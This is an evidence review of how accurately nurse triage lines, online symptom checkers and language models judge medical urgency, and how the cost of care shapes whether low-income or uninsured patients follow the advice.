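*The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) summarised ten earlier reviews. In one of them, the share of calls with appropriate advice ranged from 44% to 98%, with a median of 75%. The range is wide partly because researchers judged the advice by different standards, including expert opinion, the later diagnosis and the patient's own view. *Safety of Clinical and Non-Clinical Decision Makers in Telephone Triage* (Wheeler, Greenberg and colleagues, 2015) found that, on average, 91% of nurses' referrals and 82% of physicians' were to the right person and place at the right time.

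Few studies track what happens to callers after the call. *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies of lines that use decision software, most of them staffed by nurses. Only four studies gave hospital admission rates that could reveal whether callers were sent to too little care, and none was designed mainly to study this. In an Australian study of callers who went to an emergency department, 38% of those advised to seek prompt care needed admission, compared with 37% of those given less urgent advice. The second group had gone despite being told they didn't need to, and many had probably become worse since the call, so the similar rates don't necessarily mean that the nurses failed to tell the two groups apart.

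Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. *Effectiveness of Acute Care Remote Triage Systems* (Boggan, Shoup and colleagues, 2020) found eight comparative studies of good enough design, all European, and only two measured safety. One of those two assigned more than 14,000 out-of-hours calls to nurses or general practitioners. Within seven days, 58 patients had died in the nurse group and 66 in the doctor group. Within three days, there were 428 hospital admissions in the nurse group and 498 in the doctor group. This is good evidence that nurses were about as safe as doctors on the telephone, but the trial did not compare telephone advice with an in-person examination.

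The other trial comes closer to that comparison. It covered about 16,400 patients who had asked their practice for a same-day appointment. Some received a call from a doctor, some received a call from a nurse, and the rest received the usual service. Slightly more patients were admitted to hospital within a week after telephone triage (1.1% with doctors and 1.2% with nurses, against 0.9% with the usual service), but that difference could be due to chance. Eight patients died across the three groups, too few to show whether telephone triage affects the risk of death.

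### How often the advice is too urgent

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) assessed whether advice in 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish services sent callers to too little or too much care. A panel of 24 doctors listened to the calls, with the identity of the service masked, and rated each decision. The table shows the errors they considered clinically relevant, as a share of all calls.

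| Who answered | Under-referral | Over-referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses using decision software | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| General practitioners | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Doctors from various specialties | 6.1% | 8.2% |

Per 1,000 calls, the nurses under-referred 36 fewer people than the general practitioners and over-referred 48 more, or four extra over-referrals for every three under-referrals avoided. The nurses' results are better unless an unneeded referral is at least three-quarters as bad as a missed one. Even a large bill would seldom be that bad compared with a missed emergency, but many of the under-referrals were less serious than emergencies, so the bill could still matter.

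The two groups may differ in more than caution. The nurses' calls lasted almost five minutes on average, compared with about three for the general practitioners, and the panel rated the nurses better at asking the essential questions. The ratings are also somewhat subjective, because only one doctor assessed each call and assessors tended to favour colleagues from their own type of service.

The Mayo figures suggest more over-referral, but they cover only calls about which nurses consulted an emergency physician. The protocol had placed most of these 15,196 callers in the "seek immediate care" category. The physician lowered the urgency for 34% of the callers and raised it for 10%. Fogelson and colleagues note that designers deliberately make these protocols cautious.

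About a third of the callers whose urgency the physician lowered went to an emergency department within 72 hours anyway, and 92% of those visits ended with the patient going home. The patient also went home after 89% of the visits by callers whose urgency the physician had raised. Going home doesn't mean the visit was unnecessary, since a person with possible appendicitis may need a scan and then go home because the scan is clear. Fogelson and colleagues did not look at missed diagnoses or deaths, so their results don't show whether the physicians were right to lower the urgency.

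### Nurses and call handlers without clinical training

On England's NHS 111 line, call handlers without medical training use software to assess callers first. They pass about half of calls to an urgent care service, where a clinician, usually a nurse, assesses the patient again by telephone. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone*, linked 98,946 of these twice-assessed calls to hospital records. The clinicians lowered the call handlers' urgency rating in 74% of cases and raised it in about 12%.

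| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of callers they rated as needing care within 2 hours | 71% | 20% |
| Of those callers, share who went to an emergency department within 24 hours | 21% | 46% |
| Of those callers, share who went into hospital as inpatients within 24 hours | 9% | 18% |
| Of all who became inpatients, share they had rated as needing care within 2 hours | 82% | 45% |

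The call handlers identified more of the people who ended up in hospital than the clinicians did, but mainly because they rated so many callers as urgent. They rated 71% of callers as urgent, including 82% of those who ended up in hospital, whereas choosing 71% of callers at random would have included about 71% of them. The clinicians rated 20% of callers as urgent, including 45% of those who ended up in hospital, so they were much better at distinguishing these people from other callers.

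The clinicians placed fewer future inpatients in the two-hour group than the call handlers did. But for each additional future inpatient the call handlers placed there, they also placed about 16 people who were not admitted to hospital. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a future inpatient than to give an urgent rating to someone who will not be admitted. The clinicians still rated some of the remaining future inpatients as needing care within six hours, which brought their total within that limit to 81.5%, compared with 94.1% for the call handlers.

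This comparison is somewhat unfair to the call handlers. It leaves out the calls they sent straight to emergency care, which were probably the clearest emergencies. Callers also heard the clinician's advice before deciding where to go, so some who would have gone to hospital on the call handler's advice may have stayed at home. The two groups used different software, and much of the period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic.

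Under-referral by the clinicians again looks rare among all callers but common among those admitted to hospital. About 1.5% of all callers were admitted after a clinician had said they could wait longer than six hours, but they made up 19% of everyone admitted. The odds of under-referral differed about sixteenfold between clinicians near the two ends of the range, even though all of them used the same software. Under-referral was also more likely in very short calls.

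Using call handlers does not necessarily send more people to hospital overall. When England replaced a nurse-led line with NHS 111 in pilot areas, emergency attendances hardly changed, according to the Boggan review.

### Whether nurse lines reduce emergency visits

Health services often set up nurse lines to relieve crowded clinics and emergency departments. Cochrane's *Telephone consultation and triage*, a review of nine studies, found that staff could handle at least half of calls by telephone alone. But six of the seven studies that counted emergency visits found no difference, and one, of a nurse service, found an increase. None of the studies in the Boggan review found a fall in emergency visits either. In the 2022 review by Sexton and colleagues, though, most studies reported either no change or a reduction in the use of health services. A later review, *Identifying performance indicators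 to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, still found no consensus.

One likely reason is that nurse lines keep some callers at home who would have gone to hospital, and send in others who would have stayed at home. Telephone advice can also add a step without replacing the visit. In the trial of same-day appointments, patients who first spoke to a nurse had 48% more contacts with their practice over the next four weeks than those who received the usual service. In England the extra contacts mainly take up the practice's time, but a patient who pays for each contact might end up paying more.

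A nurse is more likely to reduce emergency visits when every caller has already asked for an ambulance. The Lab @ DC, a research team in Washington, D.C.'s city government, tested this with 6,053 people whose 911 calls the call taker judged suitable for a nurse. A computer randomly decided whether the call taker could offer one. Georgetown University reports that the share of calls leading to an ambulance dispatch fell from 97% to 56%. Among people with Medicaid, emergency department visits within 24 hours fell from 29.5% to 25.1%, while visits to a primary care doctor rose from 2.5% to 8.2%.

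### What changes when the caller pays

English callers are not billed for an unneeded urgent visit, so the service can accept many such visits to catch one more serious case. Callers in the United States would notice the price much more. *Satisfaction and Public Health Cost of a Statewide Influenza Nurse Triage Line*, an evaluation of a Minnesota line from the 2009 flu pandemic, put the cost of a call at about $12, compared with Midwestern estimates of $269 for an urgent care visit and $876 for an emergency department visit. At those prices, seeing the 16 extra people in the English comparison would cost about $4,300 at urgent care clinics or $14,000 in emergency departments. If they were uninsured, they might have to pay much of that themselves.

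The nurses' judgments can still be right for people who pay for their care. Appendicitis causes the same symptoms in England and Colorado, so evidence about which questions help to recognise it should apply in both places. But how readily a service refers people is a separate choice. A developer who copies a nurse line's referral rate also copies a decision about how much an unneeded visit matters, and the people who made that decision may not have had to consider the patient's bill.

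Free care also makes under-referral less dangerous, because callers can correct a mistake by seeking help again. Huibers and colleagues note that many patients do this and that most conditions worsen slowly enough to allow it. In one of the studies they reviewed, a third of callers who had been told to look after themselves saw a primary care doctor anyway. Earlier research on NHS 111, which Sexton and colleagues cite, found that 11% of callers given self-care advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and staff there judged that 88% of those who went had urgent needs. Fear of a bill could keep such people at home, so a free system's safety record may understate the risk to someone in the woman's position.

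American research could help show how much this matters, but few studies report what callers can afford. American studies made up 12 of the 34 in the 2011 safety review, 3 of the 31 on decision software and none of the 8 in the Boggan review. Fogelson and colleagues do report insurance, and found that it did not differ significantly between callers whose advice the physician changed and those whose advice stayed the same. However, they compared only people who went to an emergency department, so they missed anyone who stayed home because of the cost. Their insurance categories are commercial, employee, Medicare Advantage and government, with none for uninsured people.

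European studies have similar gaps. Graversen and colleagues had no information on callers' social or economic circumstances. Sexton and colleagues compared richer and poorer areas of England and found no clear link between an area's deprivation and under-referral. That is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show what happens when a poorer caller also faces a bill. *Impact of a telephone triage service for non-critical emergencies in Switzerland* (Thierrin, Augsburger and colleagues, 2021) comes closer, with 2,034 calls in a system where patients pay a deductible and then 10% of further costs. But Swiss residents must have health insurance, so these callers were still better protected than the woman in Denver.

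The Washington trial has the most direct evidence on Americans with low incomes. But Medicaid pays for most of its members' care, so they usually don't have to find the money when a nurse sends them to a clinic. Uninsured callers given the same advice still have to work out how to pay.

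## How accurate symptom checkers are, and why they over-refer

Some symptom checkers follow the same written protocols as nurse lines, but have no nurse who can depart from them. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 checkers on 50 written cases. The checkers asked 22 questions on average and took about two minutes.

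### Where the caution comes from

Some symptom checkers use rules to assign an urgency level directly from the symptoms, such as always recommending emergency care for severe pain with fainting. Others first estimate the likely causes, then show the urgency level their designers assigned to each one. Either way, the designers decide beforehand how much danger justifies a visit.

A symptom checker can identify an illness correctly and still give the wrong advice about how urgently to seek care. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, looked at 151 results from a 2015 test in which a checker had listed the correct illness first. The checkers gave the wrong urgency level in 57 of them, and in 52 of those the level was too high. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because pneumonia can be likely enough to justify a visit even when a cold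 is the most likely cause. But the checkers were clearly sending people to care for illnesses they had identified as minor.

Makers of symptom checkers have good reason to prefer over-referral, because a missed emergency can bring them a lawsuit or bad press, while the user pays for an unneeded visit. The British company Babylon, for example, drew press criticism after reports that its checker had mistaken heart attacks for panic attacks. If a checker sends someone with indigestion to hospital, the maker may never hear about it. Bangor Daily News' *Online symptom checkers often are wrong* (2015) quotes a warning that people sent to unneeded care would "bear the costs and inconvenience".

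The review *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, 2023) likewise says that symptom checkers probably over-refer because of concerns about patient safety and product liability. A comment in *Pulse*, a magazine for British general practitioners, says the algorithms are "naturally risk averse" because their makers fear missing a diagnosis.

There is also a medical argument for caution. Nguyen (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, notes that a checker cannot examine the user or notice that she looks ill, and often cannot see her medical history. The article concludes that checkers should continue to err towards recommending more care. Nguyen worked for a company that makes a symptom checker, but the argument is reasonable regardless. It does not settle how cautious a checker should be when the user pays for the visit.

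In the test by Ceney and colleagues, symptom checkers that asked more questions were much better at listing the correct illness first, but their urgency advice was hardly more accurate. Perhaps the extra questions helped to tell apart similar illnesses that require care with similar urgency.

### The 2015 test and its repeat

The best-known early test is *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015). It used 45 vignettes, 15 each for emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The checkers that gave urgency advice were right 57% of the time. They were right in 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases and only 33% of self-care cases. In the other two-thirds of self-care cases, they told someone who could safely have stayed at home to seek care.

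Schmieding and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with the same 45 vignettes. The table covers only checkers that could recommend all three levels, which were 11 in 2015 and 17 in 2020. Leaving out checkers that never recommended self-care makes the 2015 self-care results look better than they did in the original study.

| Result | 2015 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct urgency level, all cases | 61% | 59% |
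| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Self-care cases sent to non-emergency care | 36% | 51% |
| Self-care cases advised to stay home | 46% | 46% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of emergencies that the checkers missed doubled, from 21% to 43%. The newer checkers were as likely as the older ones to tell people with minor problems that they needed care, but they usually sent them to a clinic instead of an emergency department, which would have saved some users a large bill.

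The incentive to be cautious is therefore not the only influence on these products. Schmieding and colleagues do not establish why the checkers became less cautious. Part of the change may come from testing a different set of products, since only 8 of the 15 checkers that gave urgency advice in 2015 were still available.

### What the reviews of 2022 and 2023 add

*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies. In the six that measured urgency advice, average accuracy ranged from about 49% to 90%. Checkers usually did better on emergencies than on milder problems, but in one study of eye conditions, WebMD's checker gave the right advice for 39% of emergencies and 88% of less urgent cases. Users therefore cannot assume that a checker is cautious about every kind of symptom.

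Of the 14 studies in the 2023 review, nine examined whether wrong advice was too urgent or not urgent enough, and five of those nine found a tendency to over-refer. Under-referral was also common in some tests. When Yu and colleagues entered records from a Hong Kong emergency department into two checkers, Drugs.com under-referred 24% of the patients and FamilyDoctor 45%. Riboli-Sasco notes that all 14 studies took place in high-income countries, so they are weak evidence of how a checker would perform for a mother in rural Nigeria.

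### Symptom checkers, language models and laypeople

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) draws on 19 studies to compare how well these tools and people on their own judge urgency. Neither of the previous two reviews examined people's own judgment. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers and from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models. For laypeople, the studies' averages ranged from 47.3% to 62.4%.

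The language models were versions from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their scores should not be used to judge the assistants of 2026. The kinds of errors they made are still worth knowing, because a newer model could make them too without this being visible in its overall score.

| Care the case required | Symptom checkers correct | Language models correct | Laypeople correct |
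| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models got almost every non-emergency case right, partly because they recommended a routine visit so often. They advised self-care in only about one in nine of the cases where it was correct, so most people with a cold or minor sprain would be told to see someone. Those without insurance would have to choose between paying for the visit and going against the advice.

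Laypeople identified emergencies about as well as the software did, but were much worse at recognising when they could stay at home. Kopka and colleagues conclude that people need most help with that decision. Good advice on it would also save them the most money. The language models gave almost no help with it, and only some of the symptom checkers did. Kopka and colleagues single out the British health service's NHS 111 online as potentially useful for deciding whether to seek care at all. It averaged 66% accuracy across several studies.

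These averages come from studies that used different cases, so small differences between the columns mean little. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* offers a fairer comparison, because 91 American adults judged the same 45 vignettes that had been used to test 15 checkers. The adults were right 61% of the time and the checkers 58%. Most of the adults did better than ten of the checkers, but the checkers detected emergencies more reliably.

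Both ends of the range for symptom checkers are also uncertain. The 90.0% is for Doctorlink, which appeared in only one study, with a margin of error from 69% to 100%. The 11.5% is for Symptomate, in a test by Gilbert and colleagues, but the 2023 review lists Symptomate as the best checker in that test, with 97.8%. The higher figure is probably the share of its advice that counted as safe, and the lower one the share that exactly matched the correct answer on a six-level scale. If so, Symptomate can look like the best or the worst checker depending on which measure is used.

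### Why one accuracy figure misleads

iTriage, one of the checkers in the 2015 test, recommended emergency care for every vignette. It scored 33% because a third of the vignettes were emergencies, and it would have scored 100% if all of them had been.

The mix of cases can also change which kind of adviser performs better. The next table applies the averages that Kopka and colleagues report to three invented sets of cases, leaving out their separate "urgent" level.

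| Mix of cases | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal thirds | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| Half emergency, half non-emergency | 72% | 80% | 69% |
| 10% emergency, 40% non-emergency, 50% self-care | 56% | 50% | 53% |

The language models rank last in the first and third sets and first in the second, which has no self-care cases. Their best published score, 76.0%, came from a test on emergency department patients that also included no self-care cases, so it doesn't measure whether an assistant ever tells people they can stay at home.

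Overall accuracy can stay about the same even when accuracy on emergencies and on self-care cases changes a good deal. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared laypeople's answers on traditional vignettes with their answers on cases drawn from real patients' questions. Overall accuracy was about 61% on the traditional vignettes and 62% on the realistic cases. But on the realistic cases, people recognised more of the emergencies (79% against 68%) and fewer of the self-care cases (35% against 47%).

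Accuracy scores also weight every error equally, which is a problem. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose two tools each advise the same 100 people, who all follow the advice. A clinic visit costs $150 and an emergency visit costs $1,000.

| | Cautious tool | Relaxed tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 people with an emergency | 10 correct | 5 correct, 5 sent to a clinic |
| 40 people who need a clinic | 35 correct, 5 sent to emergency care | 20 correct, 20 told to stay home |
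| 50 people who can stay home | 25 correct, 25 sent to a clinic | 45 correct, 5 sent to a clinic |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Cost of unneeded care | $8,000 | $750 |
| Emergencies missed | 0 | 5 |

Both tools are 70% accurate. The cautious one misses no emergencies but costs its users $8,000 in care they did not need. The less cautious one costs them $750, but it misses half the emergencies and keeps 20 people away from a clinic they should have visited. Most people would probably choose the cautious tool if an insurer paid. Without insurance, 30 people who had no emergency would have to pay the $8,000, and some of them may not be able to afford their share.

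A tool can score well without telling cases apart. If 70 of the 100 people had needed a clinic, a tool that always answered "see a doctor this week" would also have been 70% accurate. It would have missed every emergency and sent everyone with a minor problem to pay for a visit they didn't need.

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) recommends that researchers use realistic cases and report accuracy separately for each urgency level, along with the tendency to over-refer and the share of advice that is safe. These figures would distinguish the two tools in the example. But as with nurse lines, the safety figure usually leaves out unneeded visits. Ceney and colleagues counted all 141 answers to self-care cases in their test as safe, though about half sent the person to a health service. Kopka and colleagues propose widening the definition of safety to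 include needless worry, but do not mention the patient's bill for an unneeded visit.

### What real users do with the advice

All these tests rest on the assumption that people follow the advice, which researchers have rarely checked. None of the 14 studies in the 2023 review measured whether users followed it. Most of the available evidence covers what checkers recommend to real users and what those users say they plan to do.

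*Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* describes 26,646 assessments by a large American health system's symptom checker. The checker advised 29% of users to call an ambulance, go to an emergency department or get medical advice within four hours. It told another 13% to ask a pharmacist and only 1% that they could safely manage at home. Nobody compared the advice with what the users needed, so some of the referrals may have been necessary, but 1% is very low for a service open to people with minor illnesses such as colds.

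A symptom checker that over-refers by a doctor's standard does not necessarily increase the number of visits, because many users were already planning to seek care. Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, studied users of a chatbot called Buoy. The data covered about 158,000 consultations, according to a summary by Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. After using the chatbot, 32% of users planned to seek less urgent care than before and 4% planned to seek more urgent care. In a similar study of the Ada app, 12.8% planned less urgent care and 1.2% planned more. These averages may not apply to someone who had planned to stay home because of the cost, since a checker could only move her towards more care.

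People also don't always seek the care they plan to seek. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* surveyed people who had used a checker. Of the 26 respondents who remembered being told to go to an emergency department, 14 went. Lack of insurance is unlikely to explain most of the 12 cases in which people did not go, since 97% of all respondents had health coverage. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many people treat a checker's most urgent advice as one opinion among several. Kopka and colleagues also cite an evaluation by England's health service in which symptom checkers did not seem to reduce the use of care.

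In a Canadian study included in the 2023 review, Chan and colleagues estimated that hospital visits could have fallen by 55% if 581 patients in emergency departments and family practices had followed a symptom checker's advice. Delayed care might have caused harm in 2% to 3% of cases. If both percentages refer to the same group of patients, that is roughly 18 to 28 avoided visits for each harmful delay.

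## What a missed referral and an unneeded one cost a person short of money

Whether 18 to 28 avoided visits are worth one harmful delay depends on how much harm a delay does and how much a visit costs the patient. Research on the price of care gives a rough idea of both. It also shows what people do when they have to pay, which matters because an assistant can only advise them.

### Waiting with a heart attack

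Heart attacks are a good test of whether money delays urgent care, because treatment works best in the first hours. Kim Smolderen and colleagues studied 3,721 heart attack patients at 24 US hospitals and recorded how long each took to arrive after the first symptoms. *The Acute Dangers of Insufficient Health Insurance* (2010), CardioExchange's interview with Smolderen, gives the results.

| Patients | Arrived within 2 hours | Waited more than 6 hours |
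| --- | --- | --- |
| Insured, not worried about cost | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| Insured, worried about cost | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| Uninsured | 27.5% | 48.6% |

Uninsured patients were more likely to wait over six hours than patients with insurance and no worries about cost, by about nine in every 100. But 39 in 100 of those insured patients waited that long too, so money explains only part of the delay. The study leaves out people who died at home or never went to hospital. If many of them were short of money, the real gap is wider.

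Smolderen pointed out that many of the worried patients had private insurance. In *Financial Barriers to Health Care and Outcomes After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Rahimi, Spertus and colleagues, 2007), about 18% of heart attack patients said they had avoided health care because of its cost, and more than two-thirds of those patients were insured. An assistant that only asks whether someone has insurance would miss insured people who avoid care because of its cost.

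The evidence on whether insurance affects delay is mixed. *Insurance and prehospital delay in patients ≤55 years with acute myocardial infarction* (Chen, Wang, Smolderen and colleagues, 2015) found no link between insurance and waits of more than 12 hours among 2,951 US patients. Perhaps worry about a bill adds a few hours, while people who wait longer than half a day have other reasons. The same team found that 17% of patients in Spain, where everyone is insured, waited more than 12 hours, compared with 29% of American men and 38% of American women, but the two countries differ in much besides insurance. In an earlier study reported by Health Imaging's *AIM*, people from poorer neighbourhoods waited longer even after the researchers allowed for insurance and distance from the hospital.

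People with milder problems also wait. In *Access and care issues in urban urgent care clinic patients*, 71% of patients at an American clinic had been ill for more than two days, and those without insurance were more likely to have delayed. Of those who delayed, 26% gave lack of insurance as a reason, but 50% said they had not been in enough pain until then. Waiting to see whether the pain gets worse is sensible for most stomach aches, but someone with early appendicitis might also wait.

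### People give up needed and unneeded care alike

The people in these studies were not randomly assigned their insurance, so the uninsured may have differed from the others in ways that also affect delay. A much older experiment avoids that problem by assigning insurance at random. Between 1971 and 1982, the research organisation RAND recruited 2,750 American families, with more than 7,700 members under 65, and randomly assigned each family a plan. Some plans paid for everything. Others made the family pay 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill, up to a yearly limit of $1,000 or 5% to 15% of its income, whichever was less.

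*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that people who had to pay made one or two fewer visits to a doctor each year, and had 20% fewer hospital stays, than people whose care was free. Most of the reduction came from people who decided not to seek care at all. Once someone had seen a doctor, the charges had only a modest effect on what followed. The woman with the stomach ache is still at home deciding whether to go, which is the point at which charges have the most effect.

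RAND's researchers also sorted medical conditions by how much a doctor's care helps. The table shows the share of adults who sought care at least once in a year for each type of condition. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

| How much care helps | Free care | With charges | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly effective, acute conditions | 28% | 19% | 32% |
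| Highly effective, chronic conditions | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Quite effective | 23% | 18% | 22% |
| Less effective | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| Rarely effective | 11% | 7% | 36% |
| Self-care works as well as a doctor | 39% | 29% | 26% |

When charged for care, adults cut back on highly effective care for acute conditions by about a third, and on visits they could have replaced with self-care by about a quarter. If they could tell which visits they needed, they would have hardly cut the effective care and would have cut the replaceable visits steeply. Charges also deterred people with low incomes more than others, and poor children in particular.

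Yet the average participant's health did not suffer. Those with charges even worried less about their health and had fewer days of restricted activity, a measure that included time spent getting care. The table groups conditions, not individual visits, so people may have skipped the milder cases within each group. That could explain why average health did not suffer, and it would mean people are better at judging which visits they need than the table suggests.

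The exceptions were the poorest and sickest 6% of participants, who did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured. Their blood pressure improved enough to lower the projected death rate among people with high blood pressure by about 10%. These families had a cap on what they could owe, which an uninsured person today does not have.

### When the price of medicine rises

Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021), in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, found a much larger effect on health. They used a quirk in Medicare's drug coverage, under which members paid about a quarter of the price of their drugs until the total price for the year reached roughly $2,500, then paid the full price until they had spent much more. The $2,500 threshold was the same for new members whether they joined early or late in the year. Most people join in the month they turn 65, so someone with a February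 birthday could get about $228 worth of drugs a month before the price jumped, while someone with a September birthday could get about $628 worth.

Birth month is close to random, so the researchers could use it to compare people whose drug spending was high enough for the limit to matter. Each $100 cut in the monthly budget raised the death rate by 13.9%, or about one extra death a month for every 6,100 people. To check whether this was a coincidence, they made 541 similar comparisons among people whose birth month did not affect their drug budget. The original effect was larger than the effect in 527 of them.

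The patients at greatest risk of a heart attack or stroke cut back on their heart drugs about four times as much as patients at lower risk. The cutbacks were similar in richer and poorer areas, so low income alone does not explain them. In a separate survey of Medicare-age people who took medication, only a third thought that missing it for up to a month could have serious consequences.

The increase in deaths is not a measure of how dangerous it is to skip a visit. Stopping some blood pressure drugs suddenly can be worse than never having taken them, while staying home with indigestion may do no harm. The more useful finding is that people did not prioritize the care that mattered most to them. Neither they nor the RAND families had an adviser to tell them which care they could safely skip, so good advice could plausibly help.

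### What an unneeded visit costs

The price of a visit depends on the hospital, the tests and the patient's insurance, so any single figure is rough. *Evaluating Patient Compliance With Nurse Advice Line Recommendations* (2004), a study of Denver's nurse line, used average local charges of $137 for a clinic visit and $969 for an emergency visit in about 2000. General prices in the United States have risen by roughly 90% since then. Adjusting for that, and adjusting the 2009 estimates from Minnesota in the same way, gives these approximate prices for today:

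| Visit | Approximate price today |
| --- | --- |
| Clinic | $260 |
| Urgent care | $420 |
| Emergency department | $1,400 to $1,800 |

These prices are adjusted from older ones. Hospital prices have risen faster than most, so the emergency figure is probably too low, especially for a stomach ache that leads to a scan. If the woman earns $16 an hour before tax, she would have to work almost three full weeks to pay an $1,800 bill and about two days to pay for a $260 clinic visit. Charity care or a sliding scale could reduce either bill.

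Many people already give something up to pay for care. West Health's *One-Third of Americans Making Financial Trade-Offs to Pay for Healthcare* (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 20,000 adults in the summer of 2025. In the previous year, 15% had borrowed money for health care, and 15% had rationed their prescriptions or not taken them as directed. About a third had made at least one such sacrifice. The share was 55% in households with incomes under $24,000 and 62% among uninsured people. In a second survey later in 2025, 26% said they had put off surgery or other medical treatment because of cost.

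So an unneeded visit can harm someone's health as well as their finances. If the woman pays for a needless examination by taking her blood pressure tablets less often to make them last, the visit has made her less safe. The bill may also keep her from seeking care the next time she is ill, as her last one is doing now. The surveys are consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it, because they do not follow people from a particular bill to a later decision about care.

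### More people exposed to the full price in 2026

Until the end of 2025, extra federal subsidies lowered premiums on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people without job-based or public coverage can buy insurance. KFF's *Costs, Coverage, and Enrollment Changes* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected 2.0 million more uninsured people in 2026 and 3.5 million more in 2027 than if the subsidies had continued. The first figure is less than half the Urban Institute's estimate of 4.8 million.

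Marketplace enrolment then fell by about 3 million, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million*. Covered California's *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits* puts the national fall at 2.6 million. In California, 19% of enrollees, or about 371,000 people, ended their coverage. Some people who leave a marketplace find other insurance, so neither national figure is a count of the newly uninsured. A survey described in KFF's *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026) comes closer to measuring this group. It re-interviewed 1,117 people who had marketplace plans in 2025 and found that one in ten had dropped their plan and were uninsured by early 2026.

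Many people who kept their insurance switched to plans with lower premiums and higher deductibles. KFF found that the average deductible rose by 37%, or more than $1,000 a person, which implies a new average of more than $3,700. Someone with such a plan who has had no other care that year could pay an entire $1,800 emergency bill herself, though her insurer may have negotiated a lower price. When a user says "I have insurance," an assistant can no longer infer much about whether she can afford to go.

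### Whether callers do what the nurse says

Both kinds of wrong advice do harm mainly when people follow them. *Patient compliance with telephone triage recommendations* (Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher, 2012) pooled 13 studies of nurse lines and found that 62% of callers followed the nurse's advice, though the rate varied widely between kinds of advice.

The Denver study relied on callers' own reports of what they had done. Three other studies used health records instead: *Follow-through after calling a nurse telephone advice line* (Zimmer, Quan and colleagues, 2010) in Calgary, Canada; *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) in Australia; and *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) for NHS 111 in London.

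| Place | Told to go to an emergency department | Told to see a doctor or clinic | Told to stay home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denver | 75% | 52% | 91% |
| Calgary | 52% | 43% | 84% |
| Australia | 69% | 65% | 78% |
| London | 42% | 35% | 83% |

In all four places, people were most likely to follow advice to stay home, which takes no effort, and least likely to follow advice to see a doctor or clinic. The London figure for seeing a doctor is probably too low, because the records left out ordinary daytime appointments. But *Concordance between 8-1-1 HealthLink BC Emergency iDoctor-in-assistance* (Duncan, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) found the same gap in British Columbia, where a doctor spoke to callers after the nurse. Of the callers told to go to an emergency department, 73% went, while 41% of those told to see a family doctor immediately did so within a week. Callers without a regular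 family doctor were less likely to book a visit.

An assistant's mistakes may therefore have unequal effects. If it wrongly tells someone to stay home, she will probably stay, but if it wrongly tells her to go to a clinic, there is a fair chance she won't go and so won't pay for a visit.

### Income, insurance and the reasons people give

The Denver callers most resemble the woman with the stomach ache, since 34% were uninsured and 46% had Medicaid. Callers in managed care plans, most of them through Medicaid, followed the advice about as often as everyone else. The study did not report uninsured callers separately, and it reached only 39% of the people it tried to survey, so it does not show whether being uninsured affects how often people follow the advice.

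Even where visits are free or heavily subsidised, poorer people are sometimes less likely to follow advice to seek care. In Calgary, Zimmer and colleagues found that people with lower incomes were less likely to follow advice to go to an emergency department or seek care within 24 hours, but more likely to follow advice to stay home. In Australia, a caller's own income and private insurance made no clear difference, but people in some better-off areas were more likely to see a doctor when told to. The odds of going to an emergency department as advised were about a third lower for Australians in rural and remote areas, and lowering the price of a visit will not help people who cannot get there.

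In Washington, D.C., nurses handling 911 calls could deal with that problem by referring a caller to a clinic with walk-in slots and booking a ride that Medicaid paid for, according to The Lab @ DC. The trial tested the nurse, the clinic and the ride as a package, so its results cannot show how much the ride contributed.

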